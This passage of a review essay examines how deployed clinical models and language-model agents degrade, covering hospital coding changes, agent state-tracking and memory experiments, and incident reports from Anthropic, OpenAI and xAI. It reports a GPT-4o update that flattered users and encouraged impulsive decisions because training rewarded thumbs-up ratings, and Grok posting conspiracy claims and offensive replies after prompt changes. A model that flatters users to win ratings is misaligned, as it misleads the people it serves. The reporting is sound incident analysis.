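The clearest abrupt failures come from hospitals that changed how they record data. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced CareVue, the record software in its intensive care units, with MetaVision. Every measurement got a new code. The code for heart rate, for instance, changed from 211 to 220045.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, worked out how this would have affected a model in use. They had records of 21,877 intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012. The public version of these records has scrambled dates, so they obtained the true years under a special agreement. Their models used data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die there. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives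 a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The table gives the largest drop in AUROC between the first test year, 2003, and any later year.

| Model | Raw codes | Codes grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM, a neural network | 0.22 | 0.13 |
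| GRU-D, a neural network that allows for missing values | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The performance of models that used raw codes fell rapidly at the 2008 switch. Nestor and colleagues retrained the models every year on all earlier data, but most still did not recover quickly, probably because the new codes made up only a small part of the accumulated history. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new records.

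The right-hand column comes close to an experiment on the cause. Clinical experts sorted the 181 raw measurements into 68 categories, so that heart rate fell into the same category under either code. The patients and their medical care were the same in both columns, so most of the drop in performance must have come from the renaming. On a second task, predicting stays of more than three days, the same grouping cut the random forest's drop from 0.10 to 0.03. An ordinary test, which shuffles all the years together as most studies of these records do, would have hidden the problem. The random forest with raw codes scored 0.82 on that test, but averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.13, when tested year by year on future patients.

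The same hospital also switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of diagnosis codes, in October 2015. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, studied how this affected models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Since the commercial sepsis models are not public, they built replicas from the list of inputs that the software company Epic uses. They trained these on patients from 2008 to 2010 and never updated them. The table gives the AUROC in each period.

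| Replica | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network, no ICD codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, no ICD codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

The neural network's performance held steady for years but ended up little better than guessing. When Yang and colleagues removed the nine inputs that relied on ICD codes, among them diabetes and heart failure, about four fifths of the decline disappeared. With training data from all years, those inputs raised the network's AUROC only from 0.783 to 0.787. Logistic regression's AUROC fell by about 0.08 with or without them, so the switch of codes can't explain its decline. Doctors also took fewer laboratory samples early in a patient's stay. The definition of sepsis depends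 partly on when they order such samples, so the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours to 12.

Neither study can show whether performance fell within a day, because Nestor and colleagues have one score per year and Yang and colleagues have one per three years. We can only infer from the cause that the failures were sudden, since a code is either in use or not.

Grouping the codes by meaning did not work as well in 2015 as it had in 2008. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used 239,246 admissions to the same medical center to train a separate death-prediction model for each year from 2008 to 2019, and tested every model on every year. Although they first merged the old and new diagnosis codes into common chapters, models did best when the training and test years were on the same side of the ICD switch. The new edition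 has about 68,000 codes, up from 13,000, and some diagnoses and procedures seem to have moved to different chapters, which merging the codes does not correct. The privacy rules for these records blur each date by up to a year, which may make the break look sharper than it was, but the main findings held up when the researchers grouped the data into three-year periods.

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 made somewhat more mistakes on patients from 2017 to 2019 but did not collapse. Per 100 patients, it missed 1 more of the 11 who had sepsis and raised 7 more false alarms among the 89 who did not.

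### Changes that harm some patients and not others

Large changes in hospital data don't always harm a model's performance, and when they do, the harm may not show up in the overall average. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) examined both possibilities in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

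In February 2015 two of the Toronto hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, to a more sensitive version. The upgrade produced no detectable shift in the data, although *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists a switch of laboratory hardware among the changes that can make predictions fail.

Less conspicuous changes did more damage at another of the hospitals, where doctors began to order fewer BNP tests, which help to diagnose heart failure, and fewer D-dimer tests, which help to rule out blood clots. One change came in 2015 and the other in 2018, but the paper is inconsistent about which came first. The AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. After the BNP change, it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After the D-dimer change, it fell by 0.16 for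 those with digestive diseases and 0.11 for those with tumours. With so many subgroups, a few large drops could be due to chance. Still, a hospital that tracked only one overall score could easily have missed a serious failure in one group of patients.

### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

Simulations leave out what staff do when a model goes wrong. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) records Epic's sepsis predictor in live use in the months around the arrival of COVID-19. The study aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

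| Weeks from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Alerts had been level for two months, then rose by 31 percent between weeks 2 and 3. The University of Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many.

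Part of the rise in the last column can be explained without any fault in the model, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the healthier patients were gone. If none of those patients would have set off an alert and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen from 9 to about 14 percent by week 3. The rest of the rise reflects 410 additional alerts a day. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether these alerts were wrong, and many of the remaining patients were very ill. Even correct alerts may have been of little use, since hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis. The service failed abruptly, in that staff stopped using it, but the record does not show that the model's predictions had become worse.

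### Where the evidence on causes agrees

Vela and colleagues argue that the true causes of ageing lie in the models, not in the data. The hospital studies trace failures to changes in the data, often ones that happened on a known date. The two accounts are compatible. In Basel, a neural network failed under the same weather in which ridge regression kept working. In Boston, the ICD switch made one sepsis model fail but had no visible effect on another with the same inputs. In both cases, the model that failed had relied on something that then changed.

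A simpler model can degrade more than a complex one. Yang and colleagues also built replicas from the inputs of another company, Dascena, which are mostly vital signs such as pulse and temperature. Among these replicas, the neural network lost only 0.016 in AUROC over the decade, while logistic regression lost 0.047. The choice of inputs mattered more than the type of model. This could not be seen from scores at launch, when the network that later collapsed was the best of the Epic replicas.

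The simulations and the hospital records differ more in timing. The breakage points on Vela and colleagues' charts are model ages, which suggests that an operator could avoid them by retraining in time. At Beth Israel Deaconess, performance fell when the hospital changed its software in 2008, regardless of the model's age. A model trained the month before the switch would have had no more information about the new codes than one trained in 2002, and performance fell even for the models that Nestor and colleagues retrained every year. More frequent retraining would have shortened the bad period but not prevented it. However, the hospital knew when it would change its software, and could have tested the model on records from the new system before the switch.

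## Experiments on where language-model agents break

Researchers can use archived records to check how well a sepsis model would have predicted sepsis, but not how an agent would have behaved, because an agent's actions affect what it reads next. They therefore test agents in small artificial worlds, where they can raise the difficulty step by step. Most of these experiments use models well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact points at which the agents failed are less informative than how steeply performance fell and what failed first.

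### Losing track of the world

Song and Cai found the limit on tracking changing facts in three simulated tasks. In a puzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order. In a navigation task, it crosses rooms whose doors open with keys or switches. In a tool task, it makes a series of calls that depend on the results of earlier ones.

The experiments varied state size and state dependency. State size is the number of things the agent must keep track of at once, such as the rooms, containers and items in the puzzle. State dependency is the number of conditions that must hold before an action is allowed. For example, opening a door has a higher state dependency if the agent needs the key and must set two switches than if it needs only the key.

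At each step, the agent made three calls to its model. The first chose an action, the second updated a written record of the world, and the third checked the action but couldn't change it. The simulator held the true state, so the researchers could compare the record with it after every step.

The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, with state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 and dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6. Each of the 16 combinations had 100 runs of up to 40 steps. On the puzzle, every run succeeded at size 5. At size 10, success fell as dependency rose, and at sizes 20 and 40 every run failed. Song and Cai then kept the dependency at 1 and tried sizes in between to estimate the size at which each of four models broke.

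| Model | State size at the boundary |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9 |

All four models are weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Song and Cai write that stronger models reach the boundary later, but GPT-4o reached it before the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o mini. An operator therefore can't assume that a generally better model has a higher limit. If these figures held for a service that tracks 17 items, switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o would immediately push it past the boundary.

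The boundary also depends on the task. In the navigation task, size and dependency both lowered success, so a moderate amount of each could together make an agent fail. In the tool task, dependency caused failures even at size 5.

### Can a grid show a true jump?

Song and Cai compare the collapse to water boiling, but they don't claim a phase transition in the physicist's strict sense, which requires an infinitely large system. They test whether success falls by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings. A smooth curve can meet that criterion if it is steep and the settings are far apart, as they are between 10 and 20 items, where the load doubles. Finer scans help only up to a point, because state size is a whole number and no experiment can separate a jump from a very steep slope between 14 and 15 items.

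The data do, however, rule out the simplest kind of compounding, in which each item carries the same small, independent risk of error however many others there are. The success rate with 20 items would then be the rate with 5 items raised to the fourth power. Even if the true rate with 5 items were 97 percent, which 100 successes in a row only barely exclude, the agent should have succeeded 89 percent of the time with 20 items, but it never did. The risk per item must therefore have risen with the number of items.

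Song and Cai argue that accumulating errors would produce a gradual decline, so they take the steep one as evidence of a capacity limit. But an accelerating error rate would produce the same results.

The experiment shows that such sudden drops exist, but not how common they are, because the task was chosen partly for producing one. The puzzle was the only candidate that met three conditions set in advance, one of which was that both pilot models had to drop at least 20 points between neighbouring levels.

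### The record fails before the action

In failed runs near the boundary, the agent's record of the state usually went wrong before its actions did. Song and Cai counted the record as lost when its agreement with the true state, averaged over a short window, fell below half. They tested three tasks and two models, with 61 to 88 runs for each combination of task and model. Across these combinations, the record was lost before the first invalid action in 71 to 78 percent of runs, and at the same step in most of the others. The invalid action came first in at most 3 percent. The median lead was two steps.

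For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the puzzle, average agreement was 84 percent three steps before the first invalid action, then 68, 51 and 39 percent at the action. Individual runs may have lost the record more suddenly than these averages suggest. A median lead of two steps means at least half the runs had lost their record by two steps before the action, when average agreement was still between 63 and 73 percent. The other runs were probably still mostly accurate then.

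Two steps is little notice, but software can act on it. The harder problem is that nobody has the complete true state outside a simulator. A harness could still check parts of the record against things it can look up, such as a folder's actual contents, before letting the agent act.

### Errors in the agent's own history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge needed for a long task, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed when simple tasks became long, and they were more likely to make a mistake when the context already contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Making the model larger did not by itself reduce this effect.

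A hypothetical agent shows how strong such feedback can be. Suppose it errs on 1 percent of steps when its history is clean, and each error in its context raises that rate by one percentage point. Over 300 steps, it would make about 19 errors on average, compared with 3 if there were no feedback. One run in twenty would still have no errors, because the feedback starts only after the first error. The same agent could therefore complete a task without error in one run and make many errors in another.

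This also means self-conditioning can't explain failure in tasks that a single error ruins. It matters in tasks where the agent can make a mistake and carry on, as in most office work and programming. In those tasks, removing the mistakes from the context should help if the harness can identify them.

Sinha and colleagues found that "thinking", in which a model reasons at length before it answers, reduces self-conditioning and lets the model complete much longer tasks in a single turn. Thinking is common in current models, so self-conditioning may be weaker in models from late 2026 than in the ones they tested.

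### Does the risk rise during a task?

If an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a run, its chance of success shrinks steadily, with no particular point at which it breaks. Ord first assumed a constant risk in the half-life model, then dropped that assumption when Hamilton's curves suggested that the risk falls as a task proceeds.

The choice of curve matters most to operators who need high reliability. Under a constant risk, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would reach 99 percent success only on tasks of up to 52 seconds. With Hamilton's typical value, k = 0.6, the limit would be 3 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and puts the 99 percent limit about twenty times higher. Ord concludes that the limits at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain.

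In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (November 2026) proved that no curve of this kind can show that the risk falls within a task, because the data mix easy and hard tasks, as Ord had already pointed out. A fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any k of 0.6 or higher within each task, so the risk may be falling, constant or rising.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure stays constant or rises during a task. If the risk is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the success rate on an equally difficult two-hour task. If the risk rises, the second hour is more dangerous than the first, so a single run with the same chance of success as the pair is shorter than two hours. In Zhao's model, that run lasts 2^(1/k) hours, or about 1.4 hours for k = 2.

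Zhao applied this to METR's two public collections, which hold about 41,600 and 24,000 runs. None of the analyses found clear evidence that the risk falls. The main analysis pointed to a rising risk for all five of the best agents in the older collection, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the newer collection, it pointed to a rising risk for nine of the ten best agents, but for none of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human participants.

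Even the clearer results depend on the assumption that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't confirm this, because each task has only one length.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption by giving models chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another, so a program can check every step. The 24-step version is the first half of the 48-step version. Each of four experiments used 100 new chains, with eight runs at each length.

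In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. That is a difference of 15.5 percentage points, and later experiments with the same model found differences of 9.5 to 14 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48. Both are small open models, much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, but they do reason before they answer.

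On Qwen3-8B, most of the performance loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the loss. Neither prompt came close to filling the context window, so tracking the remaining space would not have predicted the errors.

The risk of an error also rose within a run. If the second half of each 48-step chain had been only as risky as the first, the share of fully correct runs in the first experiment would have been about 50 percentage points higher. For gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps, the difference was 13 points. This evidence doesn't depend on comparing different tasks, and it agrees with Mittal's finding that accuracy per step falls towards the end of long runs.

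When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, its failure rate returned to that of a short task. The fresh start both shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Operators may benefit from splitting long jobs at points where software can verify the intermediate result.

Arithmetic chains are very different from agent work, since they involve no tools or changing environment. The results show that a test on short tasks can overstate how well a model will perform the same steps in a long one. They don't establish whether models become more likely to fail as METR's tasks proceed, or whether the longer tasks are simply harder from the start.

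### Ageing across sessions

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called AgingBench to measure how agents with long-term memory decline from one session to the next. They released it in May 2026 and later revised it. The results here come from the revised version unless otherwise noted.

The benchmark generates a long series of dated conversations with a fictional user and plants facts in them, such as the user's library membership number. Later conversations mention similar facts, such as a cousin's membership number. A memory system decides what to keep, and at set points the agent answers questions from that memory. The main tests covered ten memory systems and six models over 50 sessions, mostly with 18 separate histories for each combination. A strong model that read the complete histories answered 99 percent of the questions correctly, so a much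 lower score is due to the memory or the model rather than unfair questions.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms and measure each separately:

- Compression loses a detail when the system summarises or rewrites its memory. The measure is the share of planted facts that are no longer stored at session 50.
- Interference occurs when a fact is still stored but similar entries crowd it out. The measure is how far accuracy on stored facts falls between sessions 8 and 50.
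- Revision failures occur when a fact changes and the agent gives an outdated value. The measure is the share of changed facts answered in this way.
- Maintenance failures follow an operation on the system itself. The test replaces the model that writes the memory at session 30 and measures how many additional facts disappear.

The table gives the losses, in percentage points, for five of the systems with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, which is recent but not the company's flagship.

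| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw conversations | 0 | 37 | 54 | not applicable |
| Notebook edited by the model | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Mem0 | 8 | 18 | 35 | 1 |
| SimpleMem | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |

A better model reduces this ageing but doesn't eliminate it. When the older gpt-4o-mini read the entire history at every question, its accuracy on planted facts fell from 93 percent at session 8 to 8 percent at session 50. With gpt-6-luna, accuracy fell by only 6 points, to 94 percent. But when the agent had to search the raw conversations, the two models ended with similar accuracy, at 58 and 62 percent.

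An agent may show no outward sign of this. In the benchmark's first version, a lifestyle assistant kept respecting its user's stated limits in almost every answer while it lost the exact values behind them, so a monitor that checked only for broken rules would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Which kinds of ageing are sudden?

Zhu and colleagues classify compression and interference as effects that accumulate, and revision and maintenance as effects of particular events. Their average curves slope downwards, but individual histories can look very different.

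In one history, gpt-4o-mini kept a notebook that grew to about 90 notes. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 of them and left 5. This is classed as compression, but it happened in one step, and a count of the notes would have revealed it immediately. In another history, gpt-6-luna rewrote a summary after every session. The summary included the user's favourite cosmetics brand from session 8 to session 30, but as the text grew, that line moved from 40 to 93 percent of the way through it. Between sessions 31 and 35, every rewrite exceeded its word limit, and the software cut the excess from the end, including the brand. The agent had answered correctly about the brand at every test until then.

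Accuracy can also drop steeply when facts are revised. Zhu and colleagues varied how many values a fact, such as a user's current coworking space, took over 200 sessions. They asked gpt-6-luna for the latest value and the number of values so far. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end.

| Values so far | Latest, by search | Count, by search | Latest, full history | Count, full history |
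|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97 | 69 | 94 | 92 |
| 10 | 96 | 46 | 97 | 61 |
| 20 | 53 | 0 | 94 | 17 |
| 30 | 32 | 0 | 83 | 6 |

With search, the agent found the latest value almost every time when there were up to 10 values, but only about half the time when there were 20. Each search returns a fixed number of results, and the old and new values together exceeded that number. The agent failed to count the changes correctly with far fewer values, even when it could see the full history. An ordinary database field that the software updates at each change would avoid the problem.

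Maintenance failures are sudden because they follow a deliberate operation, but the operation's effect varies in size and even in direction. Replacing gpt-6-luna with gpt-4o-mini caused a 24-point loss for rewritten summaries, with a standard deviation of 50 points across histories. After the reverse switch, notebooks kept 21 points more of their facts than they did without it, again with a wide spread. An average over many agents would therefore be a poor guide to how a particular upgrade will affect a particular memory.

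How an agent fails also determines how to fix it. In one test, the user asked which bank their budgeting app worked with, and six of seven systems named the bank linked to another person's app. Zhu and colleagues then gave each agent every relevant item from its own memory. That corrected three of the six, which therefore needed better search. The other three answered correctly only when given the original conversations. They needed better record-keeping, because their memories had never kept the link or had since lost it.

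All the histories are synthetic, and some share background conversations. The experiments show how memories can fail, but not how often they fail in real use. Fifty generated sessions may also contain far more changes and lookalike facts than a real user would supply in as many sessions.

### The simulated data in *Agent Drift*

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a much larger decline in systems of several cooperating agents. Drift appears after a median of 73 interactions, and the task success rate falls from 87.3 to 50.6 percent. The decline speeds up over time, which would fit a breakage point.

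The paper's data come from 847 simulated workflows, modelled on the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models, with synthetic labels for right and wrong answers. The paper doesn't give the rules that make a simulated agent's performance decline, so a reader can't tell whether the acceleration emerged from the simulation or was built in as an assumption. The small p-values show only that the simulation's output differs between groups.

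The limitations section nonetheless reads as if Rath had observed real systems. It describes data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of up to 18 months, but according to the method section, both the workflows and the months are simulated.

Some of the figures also conflict. Rath's stability index, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first hundred and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Those two stretches alone add up to a fall of 0.54. The index is an average of four components, so it can't fall further than the one that declines fastest, yet that component loses only 46 percent of its value in 500 interactions. The figures could agree only if the index had recovered in between, which the paper doesn't report.

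Rath proposes plausible mechanisms, including contexts that fill with irrelevant text and outputs that return as inputs. Sinha and colleagues measured a version of the output-to-input mechanism in real models. But Rath's figures of 73 interactions and a 42 percent relative fall in success were not measured in deployed agents, so they are not a sound basis for an operator's test schedule.

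## Incident reports from deployed language-model services

Several companies that run large language-model services have published reports explaining why a service got worse. These reports give the dates, causes and repairs of faults that reached real users, whereas artificial tasks can only suggest how an agent might fail. Most of the faults made the service worse suddenly, but users often experienced them as a vague decline over weeks.

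### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The faults did not affect customers who called the Claude models directly through Anthropic's API.

The first change concerned reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts. In February Anthropic had set the default to high for its new model, Opus 4.6. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed to have frozen, so on 4 March the company lowered the default to medium. In its own tests, medium effort had been slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and a message in the product explained the change. Users soon reported that Claude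 Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. Anthropic had therefore detected this decline in testing before release, but misjudged how much its users would mind.

The second change was meant to reduce processing when a user returned to an idle session. In a long session, the harness normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic caches text the model has already processed but clears a session's text after a period of inactivity, so the service has to process the whole session again when the user returns. On 26 March Anthropic shipped an update that was meant to shorten such sessions by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness deleted it at every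 turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the harness deleted even the reasoning behind the current task.

The agent kept working, but with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions. It forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Because of the deletions, later requests also no longer matched the cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

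The third change came on 16 April, together with a new model, Opus 4.7, that tends to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model) limiting the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing lines from the prompt. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. The company doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how much their results vary by chance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

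### Why tests and staff missed the faults

The caching bug passed human and automated code reviews, tests of single components and of the whole product, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A test that starts a new agent and runs it straight through never creates such a session.

Staff do leave sessions open and come back to them, but two unrelated changes made the bug hard to reproduce. One was an internal-only experiment with message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later used two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

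The bug caused repeated cache misses in affected sessions, which software can count without anyone grading answers. The length limit was harder to notice because the agent kept working normally and only some results got slightly worse. Anthropic had tested the limit before release, but on a narrower set of evaluations than the one that later revealed the drop.

### How three steps looked like one decline

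The three changes overlapped only in part, and they affected different users:

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Reasoning deleted in resumed sessions | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | active | | |
| 26 March–6 April | active | active | |
| 7–9 April | | active | |
| 10–15 April | | | |
| 16–19 April | | | active |

A user who had manually selected high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. If they had instead kept the default effort and often returned to old sessions, they would have seen performance drop on 4 March and again on 26 March, then recover in two stages.

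Suppose that 80 percent of the work ran at the default effort and lost 2 points of quality, that 25 percent ran in resumed sessions and lost 8 points, and that the length limit lowered quality by 3 points for everyone. Average quality would have been 1.6 points below normal at first, then 3.6, 2.0, 0 and 3.0. Each change would have been sharp for the people it affected but small in the average. Anthropic says it began looking into complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback.

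The gap from 10 to 15 April must have added to the confusion. None of the three faults was active in the current version, so anyone still having trouble was using an older version, had been unlucky, or had found a fourth problem.

There is some outside evidence of a decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that, over time, the agent did less research before editing files and reasoned less deeply. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, and a change in the work itself could also alter such figures. Still, Laurenzo measured what the agent did rather than how users felt about it.

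### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Claude users had a similar problem in August and September 2025, when three bugs overlapped in the systems that run the models. The largest sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a summary of the company's own report of the same name, the bug affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August. For three weeks it was too small to attract much attention. On 29 August Anthropic changed another part of the system, the load balancing that spreads requests over servers. This change caused the share of affected requests to climb, and it reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

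These percentages understate how badly some users fared. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so the same people repeatedly got bad answers. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which also offers Claude, the share of requests misrouted never exceeded 0.18 percent, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004 percent. A business that tested Sonnet 4 through Google would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

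InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the other two. A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output starting on 25 August. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third bug was in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code for those chips, and it disrupted the step that picks out the most probable next tokens. InfoQ reports that it affected the smaller model Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, while Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) gives 26 August to 5 September for what seems to be the same bug.

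Users noticed the problem first, and by late August, according to The Decoder, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. According to the status notice, detailed user reports helped to isolate the bugs. The notice also describes the affected Sonnet 4 requests as "a small percentage", which may be true of the whole month but gives little idea of the share affected in the worst hour.

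In *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's two reasons for the delay. The company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A score for the final result can therefore stay level while errors along the way increase. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

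InfoQ quotes a reader, Mike Hearn, who found the apparent lack of unit tests most interesting. A unit test checks one small piece of software against a known right answer, and one might have exposed the compiler bug. But unit tests don't catch every bug either, and Anthropic's did not catch the caching bug of 2026.

### Updates that lasted hours or days

OpenAI's most notorious update failed in a different way, because it had done well in tests before release. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company gave ChatGPT users a new, sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI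 believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it on the basis of the evaluations and the trial, a decision it later called wrong.

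The trial was a weak check on this fault because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped to cause the problem. A model that flatters its users can get better ratings even as it gets worse. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, then changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

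The chatbot Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, failed even more visibly on 14 May 2025, when it began to answer unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes xAI's statement that somebody had changed the bot's prompt without permission at about 3:15 that morning. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI added that the change had bypassed its review process, and said the next day that it had reversed the change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

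On 7 July, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, an xAI update accidentally reactivated obsolete instructions. Grok began posting openly offensive replies and calling itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI says in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and experimented with the prompt to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering.

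### An investigation that found no main cause

Complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, increased around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's usage figures showed nothing unusual, but the company gave a team of engineers a week to look for causes. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that they found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. They found several small ones:

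- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the team removed it.
- A bug in the software that constrains the model's output sometimes made it switch languages in mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.
- More sessions were using compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has nearly filled the context window and continues from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each further compaction in a session.
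- Users were connecting more outside tools to Codex, and OpenAI's evaluations favoured simpler setups.

The last two are changes in how people used the product. They could make the service worse for a growing number of users even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

The team also missed a fault. On 1 October OpenAI had released a version of Codex with a security measure that removed certain settings from the programs the agent started. On some machines, programs need those settings to find fast mathematical libraries or the graphics processor's software. Without them, the programs still ran but used much slower methods. A user, johnzfitch, found the cause, reported it on 8 January 2026 and wrote the fix that OpenAI accepted the next day. In a test that johnzfitch (2026) describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a calculation took 0.24 seconds with the settings and 2.71 seconds without them.

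In its October investigation, OpenAI ran evaluations on every Codex version from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty release, 0.43. The fault depended on how users had installed software on their machines, so the evaluations could show it only if OpenAI's test machines had the same unusual setup. The fault also can't explain the first complaints, which came before 1 October.

### How long the faults lasted

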